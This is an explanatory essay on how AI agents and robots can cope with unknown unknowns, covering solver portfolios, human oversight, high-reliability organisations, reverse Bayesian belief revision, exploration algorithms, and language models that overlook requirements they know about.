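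*SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011) describes a program that shows how much a portfolio of solvers can gain. The program tackles satisfiability problems, in which a solver must find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, or show that none exist. The best solver depends heavily on the type of problem. Among problems that at least one of seven solvers could solve, Eureka solved 84% of those from industry but only 40% of the randomly generated ones. March_dl04 solved 42% of the industrial problems and 85% of the random ones.

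SATzilla first runs one solver for 5 seconds and another for 2, in case the problem is easy. If both fail, it measures 48 features of the problem, such as its size. It uses these to predict how long each of its main solvers would take, and runs the one with the shortest predicted time. If that solver crashes, it runs the next best. If it can't measure the features in time, it uses a backup solver chosen in advance.

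According to Dietterich, SATzilla solved 92% of a collection of hand-crafted problems within 20 minutes, against 80% for the best single solver. Those percentages leave out problems that none of the seven solvers could solve, which a portfolio of those solvers couldn't solve either. Such problems made up about 32% of the three collections that Xu and colleagues used. When they added hand-crafted problems from a 2007 competition to the test, SATzilla's figure fell to 80.4% and the best single solver's to 72.4%, partly because only newer solvers could solve some of the added problems. A redesigned version of SATzilla that included those newer solvers reached 95.6%.

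When one of SATzilla's solvers finds values that seem to work, anyone can put them into the formula and check. Most agents lack this advantage, and Dietterich calls it a powerful form of knowledge that ensembles of machine-learning models don't have. Even for logic problems, only positive answers are this easy to check. If the solver concludes that no values work, someone has to trust it or verify a proof that may be enormous.

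If one of the hospital robot's planners recommends corridor A and another recommends B, no quick test can show which is right. After the trip, the robot has a time for the corridor it took but not for the other. A vote among several planners wouldn't settle it either if they all learned from the same logs and none has a variable for the floor. Disagreement between planners can still serve as an alarm, and a portfolio of methods can work well for the parts of the job where results can be checked. For example, the robot can try several ways of reading a label and accept the reading that matches an entry in the hospital's records.

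### Asking a person

Asking a person is useful if they can perceive what the agent can't, have time to look, and don't simply trust the machine. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile system wrongly identified a returning British jet as an incoming missile. The Patriot crew fired, killing two people. Dietterich notes that the crew was new to the equipment, had lost radio contact with other units and trusted the system.

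The time available can matter more than the quality of the alarms. South Wales Police tried face recognition at 15 public events and found 234 people with outstanding warrants, but also got 2,451 false matches, so about 91% of the alarms were false. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) thinks that a police force could handle this by having staff check every match, but that an officer whose body camera ran the same software would not have time to check when facing someone who might be armed.

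Many agents may also need help at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, so a dark signal was a known unknown. But a car could also ask for remote confirmation before it crossed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge of requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion. Videos described in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) showed cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

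Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and reports that they worked in smaller power cuts. This time it suspended the service and directed the cars to pull over and park. It has since begun giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively. This explanation is Waymo's own and includes no figures for the number of requests or the length of the delays.

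A rule that is sensible for one machine can fail for a fleet. Suppose ten hospital robots share one human helper, who takes 3 minutes to answer a question. If they ask at different times, each stops for 3 minutes. If a power cut makes all ten ask at once, the last waits 30 minutes and the average wait is 16.5 minutes. With a 7% chance that the model is wrong, the longer average wait raises the break-even loss from about 43 minutes to about 236, but a robot that considers only its own question will still use the lower figure. The stopped robots may also block one another. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, noted that some of the taxis in San Francisco blocked one another, and that remote assistance may struggle to clear such a jam if it treats each vehicle as independent.

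### What high-reliability organisations do

Some organisations have long experience of acting on unexplained alarms. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in sufficiently complex systems. Partly in response, Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others studied nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and power grids that had avoided such accidents. Researchers now call these high-reliability organisations.

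Dietterich summarises what they have in common. They assume that their systems can fail in ways nobody has yet seen, and they treat a long run without failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough. People with different training interpret each anomaly, and a small group constantly checks whether known inputs explain the system's behaviour. Teams rehearse improvised responses to surprises. Anyone can halt operations. They also circulate reports of anomalies widely, in the hope of reaching someone who understands them. If the hospital sent the robot's wheel alarms to the cleaners as well as the engineers, somebody would probably suggest the polish as the cause.

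The evidence that these habits prevent accidents is weaker than their reputation suggests. The original researchers picked organisations with good records, so their studies can't show which habits produced those records. Hospitals have since tried to adopt the habits, and *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of the results. In one study of 32 children's hospitals, serious safety events fell by 32% over three years, but there was no comparison group. Another study compared 18 US veterans' facilities that had adopted the habits with 121 that had not. Staff at the 18 reported more safety events, but serious events did not differ significantly between the two groups. Serious events are rare, so the study could have missed a real benefit.

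Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021) found no association between overall reliability scores and serious harm to patients in 25 children's healthcare organisations (*The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*). Organisations with a better safety culture had less harm, but safety culture was one of several scores tested, so this result may be due to chance.

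Machines also lack some of what makes these habits work. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) argues that human operators provide the flexibility that lets a complex system adapt without becoming less reliable. Fifty robots with identical software can't provide 50 different interpretations of an anomaly, so Dietterich recommends building systems from diverse models. In slides on the subject, he gave autonomous systems an A for keeping track of their situation, a B for detecting anomalies, a D for explaining them and an F for improvising solutions. These grades are one expert's opinion and predate today's language-model agents.

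Habits carry over most easily when people can still perform them. For example, the hospital can let anyone near the robot stop it, as some hospitals let any member of a surgical team halt an operation.

### How much caution the unknown justifies

One objection is that this reasoning would justify any amount of caution. If an unknown unknown could be arbitrarily bad, then L has no upper limit, and pL exceeds C however small p is. The robot should then stop at every alarm, and by the same reasoning it should never leave its charging dock.

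But something nobody has imagined could also make stopping disastrous. The robot might be carrying the only dose of a drug that a patient needs within minutes. If L and S are both unlimited, the stopping rule gives no answer. As in the choice between corridors, the robot needs a reason to think one option is more exposed to surprises than the other. An alarm from the wheels is such a reason when the choice is between driving fast and standing still.

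Designers can also limit caution with a budget, as they do for the imagined adversary in robust planning. Suppose the hospital allows stops to add 1% to the robot's travel time. With one detector that flags 1% of six-minute trips, five-minute stops add an average of 0.05 minutes per trip, just within the limit. With 100 uncorrected monitors that together flag 63% of trips, the stops would add an average of more than 3 minutes. The designers would then have to raise the thresholds or have most alarms slow the robot instead of stopping it.

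The model can't calculate how large this budget should be, so the objection is right that caution requires a judgment from outside the model. That judgment is likely to drift towards too little caution, because staff notice every needless stop but may never learn of an accident that a stop prevented. Dietterich cites a general tendency of systems to migrate towards the edge of safety. The hospital could guard against this by reserving part of the budget for cargo it can't replace, so that pressure for faster linen deliveries doesn't change how the robot behaves when carrying blood.

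## Adding a new variable and revising beliefs

An agent that stops or slows down gains time, but it will meet the same problem again until somebody adds the missing cause to its model. Suppose an engineer traces the hospital robot's wheel alarms to the polish and adds "wheel slip" to the robot's list of causes of delay. Wheel slip now needs a probability, and the probabilities of the other causes must fall to make room for it. Ordinary updating can't do this, because it only moves probability among possibilities already in the model.

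### Keeping the old proportions

The best-known rule for this step is reverse Bayesianism, which *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) derives from a theory of choice. Under this rule, the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities when a new one appears. Suppose the robot had given congestion a probability of 0.6 as the cause of a delay and low battery 0.4. If wheel slip now receives 0.25, the other two share the remaining 0.75. Congestion gets 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 and low battery gets 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30, so congestion is still one and a half times as probable as low battery.

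In general, if P is the old probability, P′ the new one, and s and t are any two old possibilities that the agent still considers possible, then:

P′(s) / P′(t) = P(s) / P(t)

This rule reverses ordinary Bayesian updating, which removes possibilities and scales up the probabilities of the rest. If the robot later ruled out wheel slip, it would divide 0.45 and 0.30 by 0.75 and return to 0.6 and 0.4.

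Karni and Vierø assume that a person maximises expected utility both before and after the discovery. Under their main additional axiom, awareness consistency, the discovery must not change which of two bets the person prefers if the bets pay the same as each other in every newly discovered situation. Suppose one bet pays £10 if congestion caused the delay and another pays £15 if low battery did. For someone who values money in proportion to its amount, both are worth £6 before the discovery. Neither pays anything for wheel slip, so the person must still find them equally good afterwards. Congestion must therefore remain one and a half times as probable as low battery.

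The theorem therefore shows that anyone who accepts the axiom about bets must keep the old proportions. It is a weaker argument for keeping them, because the axiom and the rule about probabilities are nearly the same requirement.

The rule also doesn't determine the probability of wheel slip, set here at 0.25. A probability of 0.1 would also satisfy the rule, leaving congestion with 0.54 and low battery with 0.36. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't supply a person's starting probabilities either, and that the person's choices after the discovery would reveal the missing number. But a robot makes no such choices until a designer has supplied the number, which can change what the robot does. If checking the wheels takes 3 minutes and saves 20 when they are slipping, the check is worthwhile only when the probability of slip is above 0.15, so the robot would check at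 0.25 but not at 0.1.

An agent with a catch-all could take the probability of a new possibility from the catch-all's share. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, gives the example of an urn from which an agent expects a red ball with probability 1/2, a blue one with 1/4 and an unseen colour with 1/4. When a green ball turns up, the agent divides the last quarter between green and colours still unseen. Red and blue keep their probabilities, although reverse Bayesianism requires only that the ratio between them stay the same.

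Adding a variable splits every old state instead of adding a new state beside them. Karni and Vierø prove a separate theorem for the discovery of a new action, which has this effect. The probabilities of the parts must add up to the old state's probability. Suppose the robot expects a corridor to be clear with probability 0.6, and an engineer adds the floor's condition to the model. "Clear and dry" and "clear and polished" must then add up to 0.6, but the rule doesn't determine the split. If 30% of trips are on polished floors and the engineer assumes that polishing is unrelated to crowds, "clear and polished" gets 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. If the cleaners polish only empty corridors, the right figure is 0.30.

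### When a discovery should change the proportions

Keeping the old proportions is hard to defend when the new variable explains some of the evidence they were based on. Suppose the robot's 0.6 and 0.4 came from 100 delays, of which it had attributed 60 to congestion and 40 to low battery. The engineers then find that 25 of the delays were caused by slip, and that the robot had attributed all 25 to congestion. The correct shares are 35% for congestion, 40% for low battery and 25% for slip. Reverse Bayesianism gives 45%, 30% and 25%, so a robot that followed it would still treat congestion as its main problem when it should be charging its battery sooner.

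Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson made this kind of objection in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021). In one of their examples, someone's partner claims to be working late but visits the person's best friend. The person suspects an affair until somebody suggests that the two may be planning a surprise birthday party. An affair should now seem less likely, relative to an innocent friendship, because a party would also explain the visit.

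Another of their examples adds a variable. A filmgoer is wondering whether a foreign film will be a thriller or a comedy when she realises that the difficulty of the language also matters. She thinks the cinema's owner would choose a film with simple language, and she associates simple language with thrillers. She should therefore become more confident that the film is a thriller, although she has learned nothing directly about its genre.

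Anna Mahtani argues in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (2021) that the rule can contradict itself. In her example, you are staying in a flat that Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there, and you hear singing in the shower. You think Bob and the landlord are equally likely to be the singer. As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" both have a probability of 0.5. Then you realize there may be another tenant, and you assign a probability of 0.2 to that person being the singer. If Bob and the landlord stay equally likely, each gets 0.4, and "a tenant is singing" rises to 0.6. But "a tenant is singing" and "the landlord is singing" were also equally likely before. You can't preserve both ratios, so the rule has to specify which descriptions it applies to.

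Defenders of the rule can reply that these cases combine two changes, becoming aware of a possibility and reconsidering evidence, and that only the first should leave the old proportions intact. Suppose that before the visit you thought an affair had a probability of 1% and friendship 99%. You thought a visit like this had a 50% chance if there was an affair and a 0.5% chance if there wasn't, so seeing it raised the probability of an affair to about 50%. Once you think of birthday parties, you may decide that the visit had a 2% chance if there was no affair. If you start again from 1% and 99%, the visit raises the probability of an affair to only about 20%. The proportions from before the visit haven't changed, but the visit has become weaker evidence.

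*Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) formalises a two-step procedure of this kind. The agent first extends its old probabilities to the richer set of possibilities, then updates as usual. In Piermont's example, a patient gives disease A a probability of 1/2 and diseases B and C 1/4 each. A doctor tells him that C has two variants and that the tests have ruled one of them out. If the patient gives each variant 1/8 and then removes the excluded one, A, B and C get probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. A is still twice as probable as B, but it was twice as probable as C and is now four times as probable. Under Piermont's rule, an old ratio can change only if the evidence excludes part of an old possibility, and the change must favour possibilities that the evidence leaves whole.

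A similar reply works for the robot. When it attributed a delay to congestion, it was really recording any delay that its battery didn't explain. That broader category keeps its probability of 0.6, now split into 0.35 for crowds and 0.25 for slips. Chloé de Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024) extends this approach by treating every discovery as dividing a possibility the agent already had, if necessary a catch-all.

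The reply makes the rule consistent but less useful. The robot's probabilities don't show whether the slips were hidden among the congestion delays, the battery delays or both, so somebody has to check the records. And when the evidence cuts across all the old possibilities, Piermont's rule allows almost any change to the probabilities, provided that nothing the agent had ruled out becomes possible again.

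A discovery may also eliminate an old possibility. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020), a sequel to the original paper, describes an injured athlete who thinks a painkiller gives him an even chance of competing next month instead of next year. He then discovers that the drug is addictive. If he takes it, competing next month is now impossible, and never competing again is now possible. The revised rule lets the probability of an old state fall to zero while the surviving states keep their ratios. This fits the athlete's case but not the robot's, because congestion is still a real cause of delay and only its share needs to fall.

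Schipper's own objection concerns an agent that isn't quite sure of its probabilities. Suppose the robot is 90% confident that congestion and low battery are equally likely, and 10% confident that congestion is twice as likely. It acts on the view it is most confident in. After a discovery, there may be ten ways to extend the first view, each held with 9% confidence, but only one way to extend the second, held with the full 10%. The robot then acts as if congestion is twice as likely as low battery, even though it followed reverse Bayesianism in revising both its views and its confidence in them.

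Schipper thinks such a switch may suit discoveries that undermine an agent's whole picture of its situation. The effect depends on the robot acting on a single view. If it averaged over all its views, weighted by its confidence in each, the odds would stay the same.

### Whether people follow the rule

Economists have tested reverse Bayesianism on people. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2020) reports two preregistered experiments in which participants encountered events they had not foreseen. The experiments found no systematic departure from the rule in how participants then used their old information. Participants also didn't seem to expect an unknown event when they had no reasonable way of foreseeing one.

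A later account of the research, *Revising Beliefs in Light of the Unforeseen*, limits the first result to cases where the changed world still contains elements of the old one. Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025) report in *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* that when a complete change of regime was possible, participants eventually abandoned their old model for a very different one. This fits the philosophers' disagreement fairly well. People keep the old proportions when a discovery looks like an addition, but drop them when it makes them doubt how they understood the situation.

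"No systematic departure" describes participants as a group, so individuals may still have erred in different directions. Even perfect agreement with the rule would be evidence only about people's habits, which isn't enough to decide what a hospital robot should do.

### Exploring for unknown actions

Reverse Bayesianism applies after a discovery. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) asks when an agent can make the discoveries itself. It adds a special action, "explore", to an ordinary MDP. Exploring doesn't move the agent, but it may reveal an action the agent didn't know it could take. For example, the hospital robot might discover that it can ask a porter to open a door. The agent knows that actions may be missing, but not which ones or how many.

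Halpern and colleagues' result depends on the sum of D(1, t) over infinitely many attempts to explore, where D(1, t) is the chance that the agent's t-th attempt succeeds when one action remains to be found and every earlier attempt has failed. If each chance is below 1 and the sum is finite, no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal behaviour when a missing action would improve on the known ones. If the sum is infinite, their algorithm, URMAX, learns to behave near-optimally.

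Suppose the chance of success is 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on. These chances add up to about 0.64. The probability of still having found nothing after t attempts is (t + 2) / (2(t + 1)), which is 75% after one attempt, about 55% after ten, and never as low as 50%. If the known action is worth 10 per step and the missing one 20, the agent can't expect to average more than 15, however long it searches. This is true even if it knows that exactly one action is missing and what that action is worth.

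How quickly the agent can learn depends on how fast the total grows. In *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020) state the condition for learning in polynomial time, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size and the required precision. The sum of the first T chances must grow at least as fast as a multiple of the logarithm of T. A constant chance of success easily meets this condition. If the sum grows only as fast as the logarithm of the logarithm of T, learning takes exponential time.

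URMAX treats any action it hasn't tried often enough as though it led to the best possible reward, which leads it to try everything. It stops exploring in a state once the chances of success of its attempts there add up to ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of states and δ is the permitted chance of failure. For the robot's nine states and a δ of 5%, that is about 6.6. If every attempt has a 1% chance of success, the robot must explore about 660 times in each state. If the chances are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, it needs about 1,100 attempts per state.

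For these calculations, the designers must supply D, which means knowing how likely the robot is to find something that, by assumption, it can't describe. This is reasonable when the robot explores by testing random items from a finite list, because the chance of finding any one item is easy to work out. It's much less reasonable when the robot might discover that it can ask porters for help.

Rong and colleagues applied the method to a simulated humanoid robot that had to learn to walk from the centre of an arena to its edge. An action was a sequence of four joint positions, and it counted as useful if it moved the robot without making it fall. There were about 282 billion possible actions at the finer of two levels of detail and about 17 million at the coarser. In 24 hours of trying actions at random, the robot found 89 useful ones at the finer level and 131 at the coarser. With hints from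 a person about how humans walk, it found 180.

Its best gait reached 0.084 metres per second, compared with a best known speed of 0.341 for that type of robot. Another method, which repeated each useful action, found only one stable gait in the same time, with a speed of 0.0058. Rong and colleagues ran each version of their own method only once, so small differences between the versions mean little. They report that bad hints left the robot worse off than random search. The experiment shows that searching a huge space can work, but the designers had already defined every action in that space. The robot was unaware of which movements were useful, and would never have discovered an action that didn't consist of moving its joints.

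### Learning missing variables from an expert

In *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019), an expert tells the agent what it is missing. The expert mostly lets the agent learn by itself, but when the agent performs poorly enough, the expert names an action that would have been better. If the agent did not know of that action, it adds the action to its model.

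Conflicting advice about what the robot takes to be the same state can also reveal a missing variable, as in the work on blind spots. Here the robot asks the expert which variable differed between the two occasions, and the expert answers that it was the floor. The agent asks a similar question when no combination of the variables it knows can explain its rewards.

The agent then has to fit the new variable into what it has learned. It doesn't know what condition the floor was in on past trips, so it can't simply recalculate its beliefs. In Innes and Lascarides's method, the agent turns its old conclusions into new starting beliefs. For each quantity it predicts, the agent has assigned a probability to each set of variables that might affect that quantity. It keeps 90% of that probability on the original set and moves 10% to the same set with the new variable added.

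Suppose the robot assigned a probability of 0.7 to the explanation that only congestion affects its travel time, and 0.3 to the explanation that congestion and battery charge both do. After it hears about the floor, these probabilities become 0.63 and 0.27. "Congestion and floor" gets 0.07, and all three variables together get 0.03. The old explanations keep their odds of seven to three, as in reverse Bayesianism. The designers' choice of 10% sets the total probability of the new explanations, which Karni and Vierø leave open.

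The agent also replaces its old counts of what followed what with a small number of imaginary observations in the same proportions, so that new data can correct those proportions sooner if they were wrong. For example, the robot moved to 45% for congestion, 30% for low battery and 25% for slip, when the true shares were 35%, 40% and 25%. If it gives these starting beliefs the weight of 5 observed delays and then correctly diagnoses 100 new ones in the true proportions, it will put congestion at about 35.5% and low battery at 39.5%. If it gives them the weight of 200 delays, it will still put congestion at about 42% and low battery at 33%. A low weight seems wise when the discovery suggests that the robot mislabelled its old data, while a higher weight makes sense if those data are sound.

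Innes and Lascarides tested the agent on two standard simulated problems. In Coffee Robot, a robot fetches coffee for its owner and gets wet if it goes out in the rain without an umbrella. The full problem has six variables and four actions, but the agent began with one of each. Over 50 runs of 1,000 steps, it learned the best policy, and learned it faster than a version that started from scratch after every discovery. With a more tolerant expert, the agent typically never learned that it could fetch an umbrella, because it was already doing well enough without one. This made little difference to its total reward.

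The Factory problem, in which an agent shapes, paints and joins parts, has 14 variables, 14 actions and 774,144 combinations of state and action. The agent started with one variable and four actions. Over 20 runs of 10,000 steps, it again approached the best policy and learned faster when it kept its old conclusions. The expert's tolerance mattered more here, presumably because there was more to discover.

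Innes and Lascarides also prove that the agent's long-run loss falls to a level the expert tolerates, provided that every variable matters to the best policy. The proof and the experiments assume an expert who knows the whole problem, cooperates and never makes a mistake. No one in a hospital meets all these conditions; a cleaner who knows about the polish, for example, may know nothing about the robot's battery and may be wrong about which floor was polished. If someone gives the robot bad advice that contradicts earlier good advice, the robot will ask which variable explains the difference, and any answer will add an unnecessary variable to its model. Innes and Lascarides leave fallible experts to future work.

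### Starting a new state at the average

A learning agent that reaches a state for the first time must estimate that state's value without any experience of it. In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) start each new state at the average estimated value of the states the agent already knows. If those values are 10, 12 and 14, the new state starts at 12, and the agent revises this estimate as it learns.

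They measure the method by its regret, the total reward the agent loses by not following the best policy from the beginning. With high probability, the regret is at most of the order of

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T

ignoring logarithmic factors. T is the number of episodes, H the number of steps in each, S the number of states and A the number of actions. For a fixed problem, the bound grows with the square root of T, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The first two terms are the same as for the algorithm that Zhu and colleagues adapted, which knows all the states from the start. The third is the extra cost of discovering them.

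Zhu and colleagues call their bound comparable with the best existing ones. It matches the original algorithm's bound when the agent has at least H × S actions (H ≤ A/S). A robot with 18 states and 10 steps per episode would need at least 180 actions. With four actions, the third term would be about 6.7 times the first, though both would still grow at the same rate.

The guarantee also depends on what Zhu and colleagues call the homeland condition, which requires that, with high probability, no unknown state is more valuable than the average known one. They compare this to space exploration, where most places are worse than home and valuable finds are rare. The algorithm needs the condition because it relies on value estimates that are never too low. If the initial estimate for a new state is below its true value, the agent may have too little reason to return to it.

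The condition looks doubtful in a hospital. Some known states are usually better than average, and there is no obvious reason why unknown ones would be different. A newly opened corridor, for example, might be the fastest route in the building. The condition can also fail as the agent learns. Suppose the known states are worth 10 and 20, for an average of 15, and two unknown ones are worth 3 and 13. When the agent discovers the state worth 3, the average falls to 11, and the remaining unknown state is now better than average. The starting value that Zhu and colleagues describe as uninformative is therefore safe only if the agent already knows something about the states it hasn't discovered.

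Another assumption is even harder to meet. From any state, every action must have some minimum chance of leading to every other state. With 10 steps per episode, 10,000 episodes and a permitted failure rate of 5%, the minimum is about 0.4%. The hospital robot would need at least that chance of going from the pharmacy to a ward on another floor in a single step. The minimum falls as the number of episodes grows, but it never reaches zero, and most jumps of this kind are impossible. The proof relies heavily on this assumption because it ensures that the agent finds the unknown states early, within about √T episodes. The paper's main text reports no experiments that might show how the method performs without it.

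The method also adds only states that the agent can already recognise as new. The robot registers a clear corridor with a polished floor as "corridor clear", so the algorithm has no new state to assign a value to. The method suits a robot that reaches an unmapped wing, but it doesn't address a variable missing from the robot's model.

### Repairing a model after an unannounced change

In 2019 the US defence research agency DARPA began SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a programme to test agents on unannounced changes. Some teams built agents while others designed the changes and kept them secret. An agent played a familiar game repeatedly, and at some point the testers changed the game. They recorded whether the agent reported the change, whether it had raised a false alarm beforehand, and how well it played afterwards.

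HYDRA, which Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues describe in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (2024), is a design for agents that repair their own models. They used it in simulation to balance a pole on a moving cart, play a version of Angry Birds, and do a crafting task in Minecraft. A HYDRA agent plans with an explicit model of how its world works. It compares what happens with what the model predicted, and if the two differ too much, it searches for changes to the model that would have made the prediction more accurate. It might try stronger gravity or a heavier cart. In an earlier paper on the pole-balancing task, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023) reported that this kind of search handled some changes very quickly.

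The search is manageable because it adjusts numbers the model already contains. If a model has ten adjustable numbers and each can go up or down by one step, there are 20 ways to change one of them, 180 to change two and 960 to change three. The possible changes can't be listed this way for variables the model lacks. A HYDRA-style robot could discover that its wheels had lost grip only if its designers had included grip as a number, perhaps one they never expected to change.

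A repair that fits the evidence can also be wrong. Suppose the robot expects to stop within half a metre but takes two metres. Its grip may have fallen to a quarter of the normal level, or it may have been travelling at twice the speed its sensor recorded. Either repair would fully explain the long stop. The robot could test which is right by timing itself over a known distance. If it covers 30 metres in half the time it expects, the speed sensor is at fault.

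Other agents add to their models instead of adjusting what is already there. When no known event can explain a surprise, Molineaux and Aha's FoolMeTwice (2014) proposes a new kind of event and the conditions that cause it. In simulations, its plans were significantly more efficient to carry out than those of an agent that didn't learn from surprises. RAPid-Learn, from Goel and colleagues (2022), learns a new action when a change in the world makes a planned one fail. It learns by trial and error how to reach a point from which it can continue the plan, then keeps what it has learned as the new action. The agent may never find out why the old action failed, but many tasks don't require it to.

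### Additions that make the model worse

Adding a variable can leave an agent worse off even when every observation behind the addition is accurate, because a variable that makes no difference still divides the data. In the earlier example, corridor A averages 5.8 minutes and corridor B always takes 6. With records of 200 trips through A, the robot has about a 16% chance of seeing an unlucky sample and wrongly choosing B. If an engineer adds a useless variable, such as the colour of the signs, and the robot estimates A's travel time separately for each of two equally common colours, it has only 100 trips for each estimate. Its chance of choosing wrongly rises to about 22% for each colour.

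Innes and Lascarides' agent has some protection against this, because it starts with odds of nine to one against the new variable affecting any quantity it predicts. A useless variable will therefore tend to stay out of the robot's calculations. But the same odds mean that the robot needs evidence before it uses a variable that matters, and this delay is risky if the variable is a hazard. The hospital could have the robot slow down on polished floors as soon as a cleaner reports them, and let it learn gradually how much the polish affects travel times.

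The engineers may also add the wrong variable. If they add the hour instead of the floor, the predictions will hold only until the cleaners change their schedule. Meanwhile, the robot will expect slow trips at night, so the wheel alarms may stop, leaving the engineers no reason to keep looking. Keeping the raw sensor records would let them test other explanations later and relabel the old delays. The robot's summary would not be enough for relabeling, because it only attributes 60 delays to crowds and 40 to low batteries.

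## Language-model agents and what they fail to consider

Unlike most of the agents discussed so far, a language-model agent has no written list of variables that an engineer can inspect. Its core is a large neural network that has learned to continue text, and a surrounding program lets it read files, search and run commands. Suppose the hospital uses one to schedule the robot's deliveries. It reads requests from the wards in ordinary English, consults maps and staff rotas, and writes a timetable. No engineer has given it a variable for congestion, and no engineer can check whether it lacks one for the floor by searching its billions of numerical settings.

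The distinction between known and unknown unknowns still applies, but to one decision at a time. The scheduler's model for tonight's timetable consists of whatever it takes into account in planning that timetable. The scheduler could write a good essay on floor polish and still plan the night as if polish did not exist.

### Three ways to overlook a slippery floor

The scheduler may lack the concept it needs. For example, the cleaners might adopt a new coating that softens the robot's tyres, an effect nobody had described when developers trained the network. The scheduler is very unlikely to mention this effect, however carefully someone questions it.

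The agent may instead have the concept but not use it in this decision. If someone asks whether fresh polish is slippery, the agent explains why and recommends waiting. But when a ward requests a midnight delivery and mentions only that corridor A is the shortest route, the agent sends the robot down corridor A without considering whether the floor has just been polished.

The scheduler may instead consider whether the floor will be wet but misjudge how confident to be. It reads the rota, sees that the cleaners polish at midnight, and reports that it is 95% sure the floor will be dry by 12:30. If such forecasts come true only 70% of the time, the state of the floor is a known unknown with a badly wrong probability. When the scheduler has no concept of a wet floor, or has one but doesn't consider it, the state of the floor is an unknown unknown for that decision.

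An agent that lacks a concept needs new information, one that has the concept but fails to raise it needs a reminder, and one with misplaced confidence needs a record of past forecasts. A direct question helps to distinguish the first two cases, but not perfectly, because a question about polish may itself give the agent the idea.

### How much of the known world a model contains

Dietterich claimed in 2024 that a foundation model's modelled universe is nearly identical to the known universe. His example was the Onewheel, a self-balancing electric board with a single wheel. A foundation model trained without any examples of one should still have features that distinguish the board from familiar objects.

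The claim is plausible for anything that people have often written about or photographed. A large language model has almost certainly learned from descriptions of jaywalkers, floor polish and leaking boats. The claim is much less plausible for local or recent facts. The cleaners' habit of starting early on Fridays may not be written down anywhere, and a coating that came on the market last month is too new to be in the training data. Missing concepts are therefore probably rare in general knowledge but still common in the details of a particular hospital.

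Dietterich's caveat, that the learned knowledge may be unreliable, covers errors in what a model has learned, but not cases where a model has learned something correctly and fails to use it. An ideal predictor with a universal prior would weigh all its hypotheses in every prediction. A language model isn't guaranteed to do this, so even one that has learned a wide range of concepts may make a choice without using the relevant one.

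### Requirements that models know but overlook

A question that spread online in February 2026 illustrates the problem. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces it to a Mastodon user who wanted to wash his car and asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. In a later test of 53 models, only five answered correctly every time.

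These models presumably all have the concept of a car wash, so the failure seems to be in not raising a concept they have. But Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Model Says Walk* that a correct answer doesn't prove that a model raised the concept. It may answer "drive" because it favours driving in general or because the car has to be there. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers wrote 100 everyday choices, each in two versions that differ by one small fact. An unstated requirement rules out the convenient option in one version but doesn't apply in the other, as when someone goes to the car wash only to buy a gift card.

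Their main measure, selectivity, is the chance that a model picks the more demanding option when the requirement applies, minus the chance that it does so when the requirement doesn't apply. A model that always recommends driving scores 1 − 1 = 0. The table gives results for four of the ten models they tested. For models available only online, they used the July 2026 versions.

| | Demanding option, requirement applies | Demanding option, requirement removed | Selectivity |
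|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The human figures somewhat overstate human performance, because the same ratings were used to select the choices in the test. All ten models applied a requirement that was absent more often than they missed one that was present. For example, a scheduler with this tendency would avoid corridor A even on nights when nobody polishes it.

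The models still had trouble when an object had to be at the destination, choosing the demanding option 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of requirement. For a trip across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the average model chose driving only 46% of the time. Stating the requirement outright helped most where models had been missing it. Llama 4 Scout scored 16 percentage points higher with the requirement stated than with an irrelevant clause of the same length, which supports the view that the model had the concept but did not use it unprompted.

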